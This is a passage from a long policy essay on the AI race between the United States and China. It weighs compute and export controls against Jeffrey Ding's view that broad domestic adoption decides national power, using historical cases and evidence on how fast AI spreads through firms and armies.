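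But training runs use only a small part of the compute stock. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. The rest pays for things like experiments, failed attempts, synthetic data and serving customers. So Kaplan can play down training runs and still call computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

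The value of chips for experiments depends on how well researchers can do without them. Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If Arlia and Brevia have equally many equally good researchers but Arlia has 11 times as much computing power for research, Arlia's software improves about 2.9 times as fast as Brevia's. But if AI systems do the research, the labor also runs on chips. If Arlia then has 11 times as many AI researchers as well, its software improves 11 times as fast. These figures depend on assumed exponents, and Whitfill and Wu found mixed evidence on how easily labor replaces chips. Still, if the model is even roughly right, automating AI research makes the stock of computing power more important, even as the training run becomes a smaller share of the total cost.

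There are other reasons to doubt that progress in algorithms is independent of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that computing power and the length of the tasks AI can complete have grown together since 2019. In their model, investment in computing power also produces better algorithms, so a shortage of chips slows progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In one invented example, a method barely improves efficiency at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A country with few chips might test such a method only at small scale, see almost no benefit and drop it.

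Much of what people call algorithmic progress is also better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. If it does, Brevia could gain a lot by collecting and filtering text well, which takes skill as well as computing power.

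Kaplan's account therefore mainly weakens the version of the compute argument in which a lead in chips guarantees that a rival will lack a frontier model. Some tens of thousands of smuggled or older chips may be enough to train one if the rival knows the methods. This matters most for capabilities that need only one user, such as breaking into a power grid. A lead in chips still affects how quickly a country discovers methods of its own and, even more directly, how many AI workers it can run.

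### Whether the controls help China build its own chips

Critics of export controls argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue, guaranteed customers and practice. China might end up with a complete supply chain that Washington can't cut off.

Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips anyway. China's "Made in China 2025" strategy and its national chip investment fund both began years before the export controls. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

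This shows that the controls did not create the Chinese program, but not that they failed to speed it up. A company can receive subsidies for years and still work harder once its customers have nowhere else to go. Anthropic's better evidence is that Chinese chipmakers still lack extreme ultraviolet machines and high-bandwidth memory. More customers and money will not quickly provide either, so the controls probably do reduce China's compute stock for the next few years.

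Whether that is worth a stronger Chinese industry later depends on when computing power matters most. Someone who expects AI research to run itself by 2028 should accept the trade, but the competitor that the controls may help to create is a greater worry if the benefits of AI arrive over decades, as firms learn to use it. Selling chips to China might not hold Huawei back either. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, China uses American chips at home, which lets it export its own older chips to data centers in poorer countries.

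## The case that broad adoption decides national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects the benefits of AI to arrive over decades and to go mainly to countries whose ordinary firms learn to use it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes the fullest case for treating domestic adoption as the goal of the AI race. Ding studied which countries pulled ahead in earlier industrial revolutions and why, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern.

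Ding's theory is about economic power. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), he explained that a great power needs an economy that is both large and advanced, and that it can later turn economic strength into military strength and prestige. He wants to know why one great power's productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) accepted that it may be right to look at innovation first when the question is military power, prestige or control of supply chains. This is a large concession, since the hacking abilities of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview are a matter of military power.

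### Leading sectors

Ding challenges *leading-sector theory*, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized, according to a book review from the IMF (2024). In this theory, a country rises by inventing and dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, attributes the rise of past hegemons to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." The monopoly earns high profits while it lasts, and the new industries spur growth in the rest of the economy.

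Chinese and American leaders both talk this way. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024) quotes Xi Jinping in 2018 on the potential of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history, and President Biden on the need to "own the future." The two theories differ on several points that historians can check.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
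| What gives a country its advantage | A monopoly on innovation in new industries | Faster and wider adoption than its rivals |
| How broad the growth is | A few industries, with some spillovers | Most of the economy |
| Which institutions matter | Elite laboratories and training for top experts | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

A small productivity gain across most of an economy can add more to growth than a large gain in one industry. Suppose Arlia dominates a new industry that makes up 4 percent of its economy, and productivity in that industry rises 10 percent a year. That adds about 0.4 percentage points to Arlia's yearly growth. Brevia has no such industry, but it spreads a new technology through sectors that make up 80 percent of its economy, raising their productivity by 1 percent a year. That adds 0.8 points. If nothing else differs, Brevia will have gained about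 13 percent on Arlia after 30 years. A defender of leading sectors could reply that Arlia's new industry won't stay at 4 percent of the economy, or that other industries will learn from it, so the dispute is partly about how large such spillovers are.

### Why adoption depends on ordinary engineers

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a paper on electricity and armed forces, explains that a general-purpose technology is broad in two ways: many industries use it, and it has many different uses. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, while computers also have many different uses, from storing records to calculating statistics. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an Economic Innovation Group interview, Ding offers another test, which is whether one technology changes the other more than the reverse. AI will change how companies make electric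 vehicles, but electric vehicles are not changing AI research, so AI is the more general of the two.

Such a technology does little until people change the things around it. Steam-powered factories had one central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained very little when they replaced only the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory. They also needed better machine tools, and power stations that could supply electricity cheaply. The first industrial dynamo appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899. Their share had risen to 55 percent by 1919, and the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s.

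Somebody has to work out these changes for each industry, and there are too few inventors to do it. Ding's explanation therefore centers on education. A new technology tends to produce a new engineering discipline, as electricity produced electrical engineering and the computer produced computer science. The discipline turns what a few experts know from experience into standard methods that less gifted people can learn. Countries that teach these methods widely have engineers in more industries, so more industries adopt the technology and productivity grows across the economy. Ding writes in the book, in a line quoted by EIG's interviewer, that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most." Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "GPT skill infrastructure," where GPT stands for general-purpose technology.

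Knowledge crosses borders, so the inventing country doesn't keep the gains to itself. Ding's testimony cites an estimate that 93 percent of the productivity increases in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Most rich countries are small, though, so the share is probably lower for the United States.

Ding told Schneider and Hauser that, besides skills, adoption depends on reorganizing firms and overcoming vested interests, which are hard to measure and vary by industry. He prefers to study factors that cut across industries, such as the average level of engineering talent. That is a sensible research choice, but it means he has more evidence about skills than about the other causes.

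### Three industrial revolutions

Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 to cotton. According to the theory, the economy should have grown quickly because Britain had inventions such as the spinning jenny and profited from an industry it dominated. Ding relies on newer economic history that gives more credit to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many kinds of production. The steam engine, for example, at first only pumped water out of mines and became a general source of power in the early nineteenth century.

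Britain also had no clear lead in inventors. France was producing many of the major breakthroughs too, and Britain's rivals had better advanced schools for scientists and engineers. But Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics, which it taught in places such as the mechanics' institutes, where lectures were held at night. This is good evidence against the idea that a few geniuses made Britain rich. It is weaker evidence against leading-sector theory. Britain was ahead in both cotton and iron machinery, so leading-sector theory and the adoption theory both predict its success, and only the timing and breadth of the growth can distinguish between them.

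The theories predict different leading economies for the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the best chemists, and American students went there for their doctorates in chemistry. It also dominated the chemical industry, so by leading-sector theory it should have replaced Britain as the leading economy. Yet the United States took the lead, which Ding attributes to machine tools and interchangeable parts. American firms used these to make products ranging from sewing machines to bicycles, and in 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained mechanical engineers all over the country, and standard screw threads helped one firm's parts fit another's machines.

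Even in chemistry, the Americans were better at spreading knowledge. Their universities helped create a profession of chemical engineers whose shared methods worked in glassmaking, food processing and oil refining.

Germany dominated a leading sector and rose rapidly, though not to first place. The abstract of Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), describes this case as "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain." The United States also had a larger home market than Germany, which made mass production profitable. The figure for horsepower per worker adjusts for the number of workers but not for this advantage.

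Japan is the best case for Ding's argument. By the 1980s it dominated consumer electronics and had won much of the market for key semiconductor components. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, and in one late-1980s poll, more of them worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. Japan's total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, reached about 90 percent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s.

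Ding argues that Japan made electronics very well but was slow to use computers in the rest of its economy, especially in services. Japan's education ministry controlled the software curriculum from the center and favored a few elite universities, while American universities could set up computer science courses as they saw fit. The United States also attracted many foreign software engineers, and Japan let in few.

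In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss whether this is the real reason. David Kang, a scholar of East Asia, thinks Japan was too small to catch up and then refused to make the economic reforms it needed. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. China has four times as many people as the United States, so Kang reckons it could equal the United States with a quarter of the output per person.

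Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output reached 71 percent. One way to combine size and efficiency is to multiply them, which gives Japan about 60 percent of American power at its peak (0.71 × 0.85). By the same measure, China would have only 25 percent of American power if it matched total American output but had a quarter of the output per person (1 × 0.25). The comparison depends heavily on this measure, which gives extra weight to efficiency, the quality that adoption improves. But a government with a huge, less efficient economy can still build a great many missiles.

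Ding's reply shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not why it stalled. He told Schneider and Hauser that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed. Slow adoption of computers is therefore one cause among several, and we can't determine from a single case how much it mattered. Still, the case is strong evidence against leading-sector theory, because Japan had the industries that were supposed to bring it the lead.

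The Soviet Union is a similar example outside the three main cases. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite. But its planned economy gave ordinary firms little reason to adopt new technology, and the country never computerized on a large scale.

### From three cases to many countries

Ding told ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy institute, that he began with the industrial revolutions because he wanted lessons for AI, and that the evidence pointed away from the standard story. By some counts, his three cases are all the industrial revolutions there have been, so he did not pick convenient examples from a long list. But his theory came out of these cases, so they cannot also test it independently.

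The book therefore adds a statistical chapter comparing software-engineering education and computerization across a broader group of countries. In the roundtable, the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen describe this chapter as the check on whether the theory applies beyond the great powers. It covers only one step in the argument, from skills to adoption. If countries with better software education do use more computers, that would fit Ding's mechanism, but it would not show that adoption decides which country leads. The causation could also run the other way, because a country that already uses many computers has good reason to train software engineers.

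A study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, which Ding cites in his testimony, offers more direct evidence on growth. Measures of how widely information about new technology was spreading, such as the number of books published on it, tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending or patenting rates did. This supports Ding's complaint that governments count the wrong things. But publishers bring out manuals for technologies that are already selling, so the number of books may partly reflect a technology's success rather than cause it.

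Reverse causation is also a problem for the theory as a whole. Rich, productive countries can afford more schools and more new machines. Wei and Solingen ask whether a country's ambitions or wars lead it to adopt technology. *Engines of Power* describes a case in which war spurred adoption. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. It took the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to complete the change.

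### Electricity and armies

Ding and Dafoe apply the theory to military power. Electricity gave armed forces many separate improvements, including searchlights, telegraphs and a system that let one director fire all of a ship's guns together. It also helped indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year when it ended, and Ding and Dafoe give cheap electricity much of the credit for such increases.

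These changes took decades. British warships carried wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the navy still had only a patchy global network in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Meanwhile, experts and magazines were predicting electric rays that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, which nobody ever built. In 1904, even Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electricity, saw no military use for radio.

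Drezner and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had suggested that technologies developed by private companies might spread quickly and so narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe expect the opposite, because any army can buy a dynamo but needs engineers and suppliers from the civilian economy to use electricity everywhere. They call this the *industrial dependency hypothesis* and test it by comparing Britain with Russia.

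Russia's army trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and depended on foreign parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg, at the start of the First World War, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could learn Russian marching orders from radio messages, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

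Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which might explain all this without any special role for electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a narrower technology that both navies adopted in the same period. Russia had 18 before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. If poverty or conservative officers were the whole explanation, Russia should have done badly with submarines too.

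This is a clever check, but it doesn't fully separate the two technologies, because submarines needed electric motors and batteries, and Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn that one case has limited value for understanding others.

They conclude that AI will change armed forces mainly through many improvements in areas such as logistics, intelligence and factory output, rather than through a few new weapons. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counted from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s.

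Claude Mythos Preview is hard to fit into that timetable, because an intelligence agency could have used it at once. Ding and Dafoe could answer that it is only an early application, like the searchlights the French used during the siege of Paris in 1870. That reply is fair if hacking remains one tool among many. But if a single application can do lasting damage to a rival, it matters much less how slowly the rest of the armed forces adopt AI.

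### A marathon instead of a sprint

Ding turned the theory into a national strategy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He argues that American national security circles should prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon," but are instead preparing for a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years.

His earlier writing lists many of the policies he favors. In *The Innovation Fallacy* he asks for more support for community colleges to train people to apply AI, and for full use of the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He also wants the government to help small and medium-sized firms directly. Applied technology centers could test products and do practical research for them, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, an existing federal program, sends specialists to help manufacturers adopt new technology. He told Schneider and Hauser that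 more universities and small businesses should have access to computing power, while discussions of a national research cloud had focused on elite universities. He also favors skilled immigration and internships that industry and universities pay for together, as in Canada.

Ding gives much less weight than Anthropic does to keeping chips from China. He doubts that any country can monopolize a technology as broad as AI, and he would rather "run faster" than build what he calls "Fortress America." In the EIG interview he accepts strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, as long as they don't spread to the whole economy. He particularly objects to turning away Chinese students, because many of them would become American AI engineers. But someone who thinks computing power limits adoption could accept most of Ding's program and still support export controls, which may slow adoption in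 China. His historical cases include nothing closely comparable to chips, a scarce input that a few countries can withhold.

The program also lacks a strong lobby, because better training helps many people only a little each. The CHIPS and Science Act funded both chip factories and workforce training, but the factories got far more money and got it sooner. Drezner doubts that politicians will plan for gains that arrive decades later. Ding cites the act's training programs as proof that they sometimes do. He adds that his job was to find out what makes countries rise, and that acting on it is up to politicians.

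It is also hard to know what to teach. Ding himself notes that a policy made a few years before ChatGPT might have trained people for image recognition and missed language models. He sees this as a reason to let colleges choose their own courses, and has criticized China's attempt to introduce an AI major throughout its university system.

### How far the history applies to AI

All of Ding's winners were close to the technological frontier. Britain had James Watt as well as its mechanics, and the United States was a leading inventor of computers as well as a leading user. EIG's interviewer, Cardiff Garcia, began his summary of the theory with the condition that a country has to be "close to the bleeding edge," and Ding did not correct him. In his testimony, Ding says that innovation and adoption often go together because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it, and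 foreigners find it hard to copy a technology without its inventors' practical knowledge.

The cases therefore show that adoption can put one country ahead of others when all are near the frontier, but not that a country can neglect the frontier and still win. The theory can still apply to the United States and China, because a country whose best model is eight months behind is very close to the frontier by the standards of the steam engine or electricity. If the gap grew to several years, Ding's cases would be a poor guide.

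Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Twenty years ago many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. If AI turns out to be less general than, say, green technology, a country that prepared for AI may have trained the wrong engineers. Ding replies that researchers can measure generality early, though not perfectly. Patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. This is reasonable evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the computer, but it doesn't show whether AI also has some property that they lacked.

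The most important such property is that AI can do research. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, so its ability to replicate might drive its spread. Ding heard a related objection from people in national security, who expect recursive self-improvement to give one country "an army of a hundred million programmers" and a decisive strategic advantage.

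He doesn't claim to have refuted them, and told EIG in December 2024 that forecasters are "all just kind of monkeys throwing darts at the wall." He thinks the debate needs more reasoning both from what people close to the laboratories see inside them and from what happened with similar technologies, which is his own approach. He expects commercial use to remain messy even if AI improves itself, because companies will still have to reorganize their work and will need people to deploy and monitor the systems. He again argued for implementation over invention in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

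The reply works better against the version of the objection in which AI research speeds up enormously but firms are as slow as ever to change. In that case, the leading laboratory would have a far better model, but most of the economy could not yet use it. Ding's theory would still describe the civilian economy, though perhaps not what an army or a spy agency could do in the meantime.

But AI might also do the work of the ordinary engineers. Ding's argument depends on a shortage of people who can fit a general technology to a particular factory or office. If a model can study a firm's records, write the software it needs and train its staff, then a country with few engineers could use as many AI engineers as it had chips to run. Computing power would then matter more, and schools less. Ding allowed in 2024 that the necessary skills might change, and that adopting AI could come to depend more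 on communicating well with it than on engineering. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so some of that change has taken place in software. Managers could still resist AI to keep their authority, as US Navy captains resisted radio.

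## How fast AI spreads through an economy

A frontier lead of a year or two is worth a lot if firms and armies can put a better model to work within a few years. If they need decades, as they did with electricity, rivals will have matched the model long before most of the leader's firms have learned to use it. How long adoption will take is the first factual question that divides Ding from Anthropic and others who put the frontier first. Ding expects it to take decades, while they expect it to take much less time.

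### The arithmetic of adoption

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again once only reluctant users remain. The standard formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the year, t0 is the year when half of potential users have adopted the technology, and k sets the speed. Solving for t shows that the share reaches s in year t0 + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k. The logarithm is about 2.2 for 90 percent and about −2.2 for 10 percent, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/k years. With k = 0.15 that is 29 years, and with k = 0.9 it is 5 years.

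The slower curve roughly matches the spread of electricity. Electric motors rose from 5 to 55 percent of American factory horsepower between 1899 and 1919, which gives a k of about 0.16.

Suppose 10 percent of Arlia's firms use AI seriously on the day Arlia builds a model that Brevia can't yet match. The table shows the share of Arlia's firms that will be using AI when Brevia catches up.

| Length of Arlia's lead | Slow adoption (k = 0.15) | Fast adoption (k = 0.9) |
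|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 11% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 21% |
| 2 years | 13% | 40% |
| 5 years | 19% | 91% |

Even the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for would add few users on the slow curve, though it would quadruple the number of users on the fast curve.

The formula assumes that everyone adopts in the end and that k never changes. It also doesn't define what counts as using AI, and much of the argument about speed is over which share to measure. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites Gallup polling that puts the share of American employees who use AI at work at about 40 percent in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2023. Those figures give a k of about 0.5, which means adoption takes about nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. But the poll counts an employee who has a chatbot polish an email the same as one who hands over half the job.

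### Why electricity took so long to pay

Businesses can take longer to benefit from a technology than to buy it. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners had to rearrange their factories, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to find out by experiment what worked.

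The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this kind of delay as a "productivity J-curve." While a firm reorganizes, it pays for training, software and new procedures. Statisticians count the cost of this work but mostly don't count the better procedures as output, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 machines a year, or 10 each. The firm moves 10 of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. Output drops to 900 machines, and measured productivity to 9 per worker. Three years later the redesign is finished, all 100 workers are back in production, and they make 1,300 machines a year, or 13 each. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

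The J-curve makes weak economic statistics hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Denmark that found almost no effect of AI on the wider economy through early 2024. We would expect this result if AI adoption is slow, but also if firms are at the bottom of the J-curve. The lack of a jump in productivity therefore doesn't show that AI is useless, but the J-curve is not evidence that a jump is coming, since a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in its early years.

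### The slow view

The fullest statement of the view that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity and the internet, it may transform the economy but would take decades to do so. They separate four steps that people often treat as one.

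- **Invention** is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns those methods into products.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- **Adaptation** covers the changes in firms, laws and social norms that widespread use requires. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as part of diffusion.

Each step has its own speed limit, so sudden progress in the first does not cause a similar jump in the last. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this holds even if AI speeds up AI research without limit, so their claim directly challenges the case for racing to the frontier.

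Their example for the second step is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But developers had to keep every round safe enough for public roads, and the process took more than two decades. Developers of office software face a milder version of the problem. Employees never write down much of what they know about how their organization works, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

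For the third step, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly revealed the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

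Many people can have used AI even when it assists with little of the work done in an economy. One study found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

These are good reasons to expect delays where mistakes are dangerous. The figure for working hours is now a poor guide, because the models of 2024 could not do a day's work on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Ding, assume that people will have to do the adapting, and the comparison with electricity depends on that assumption.

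### The fast view

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The response objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. In one study, 76 percent of the doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

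The group also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used a chatbot to set its tariffs, because popular models recommended much the same formula. The government denied it, but if it was true, a single chatbot session could have set American tariffs on many countries.

In the group's own scenario, the only users who matter much are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The group accepts that AI will spread more slowly in industries that have to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't expect this to stop AI from spreading. So the two sides are partly discussing different things. Economic growth could take decades to respond to AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while AI companies use each new model on the day they finish it. The surveys of doctors and lawyers show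 that official caution does not keep people from using AI, but they don't show that hospitals treat more patients as a result.

Another argument for fast adoption, which would apply to the whole economy, is that a capable enough AI could adapt to the firm using it. Owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor because it couldn't adapt to them. A firm that hires a bookkeeper only has to give her a desk, a password and a few weeks to learn how things are done, because it already has the managers and procedures to supervise her work. If an AI could do her whole job, including the learning, the firm could take it on about as easily, and copies could start work at thousands of firms at once. The AI Futures Project makes a weaker version of this argument about current models, which people can consult much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

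Dwarkesh Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that adoption is slow because the models are not yet good enough: "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities." He said no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even one job, because the tasks in a job differ from person to person and from day to day. He expected AI that could learn like a person to arrive within a decade or two, and thought most people underestimated what would happen then.

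The best reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that a firm could take on an AI as it would a new bookkeeper, without reorganizing. This argument is weaker for a thousand new bookkeepers in a week, because the firm would have to reorganize to find work for them and check what they did, even if all of them were excellent. Some jobs also require a person whom a court can hold responsible. And until an AI can do the whole job, the firm still has to divide the work between AI and people, which is the kind of change that slowed electrification.

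### Weeks or decades for armies

Anthropic applies the fast view to war in its May 2026 paper. It predicts that when a government's model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government can deploy that ability in "weeks, not years."

Ding replied in his newsletter, ChinAI, that general-purpose technologies have never spread through armed forces that fast. Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated how far armies have built AI into drones there, and says many problems must be solved before such drones can operate in large numbers.

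Ding's other example is OpenAI's attempt to build a software product without any code written by hand. The team had only three engineers, but they still had to change how they worked. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. Their main job became designing the AI agents' environment and incentives and building ways to monitor them. He asks the reader to imagine an entire army making such changes.

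The example shows that even small, expert organizations have to adapt, but not that adapting takes decades. Anthropic's three abilities also differ greatly in how much adaptation they require. A few dozen people at an intelligence agency could within weeks start using a model that finds software flaws. A drone swarm needs drones, trained crews, secure radio links and commanders who trust it, which a better model doesn't provide.

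Once an army has all this, though, it may be able to install a better model as a software update. Anthropic's claim is therefore more plausible for an army's second or third model than for its first. A country that wants to benefit from a military lead has to do the slow work before it has the lead. This is an argument for Ding's priorities even if Anthropic is right about the weeks.

### Users and spending

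User numbers support the view that AI is spreading fast. Appel and colleagues point out that AI reached in two years a level of use that the internet took around five years to reach. The personal computer took 20 years to get from its first mass-market buyers to most American homes. A survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 70 percent of software developers used AI daily in 2026. But user numbers reflect how easy AI is to try as well as how useful it is. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was an expensive purchase, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot.

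The revenue of AI companies is better evidence, because customers seldom keep paying for something they don't use. The AI Futures Project suggests that willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people, and noted in 2025 that this willingness was growing at a historic pace. This also supports the view that AI is spreading quickly, although revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit from AI.

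An AI company's sales to a customer can grow much faster than the customer's output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Part of the increase came from developers who had previously used another tool, Cursor. In the same period, the average developer's output rose about 1.7-fold.

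### Inside software firms

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

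He and colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement alone changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. He and his colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

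The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, though longer hours may matter more elsewhere. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers. AI made people there more productive without reducing their work, and the researchers warned of burnout.

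Ten months is very fast by the standards of electricity, which favors the fast view. So does the speed of the company's reorganization, which took less than a year, while factory owners needed decades for theirs. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the company had AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company may not have reorganized well, however. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but this measure would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

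Other results fit the slow view. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most firms have a lot of old code, which may limit the gains from AI as old factories, built around shafts and belts, limited the gains from the electric motor. The company was also close to a best case, with enthusiastic managers and no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

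A pull request is not yet something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work beyond that stage. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

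In one study, the effect of AI tools on software developers' output shrank at every step toward the customer. With all the tools in use, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and the number of releases, or finished versions offered to users, by 30 percent.

The best-known comparison, a 180 percent rise in commits against a 30 percent rise in releases, slightly exaggerates the gap. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary for MIT's business school, Eastwood notes that the study has no estimate of how fully autonomous agents affect releases, because such agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 percent.

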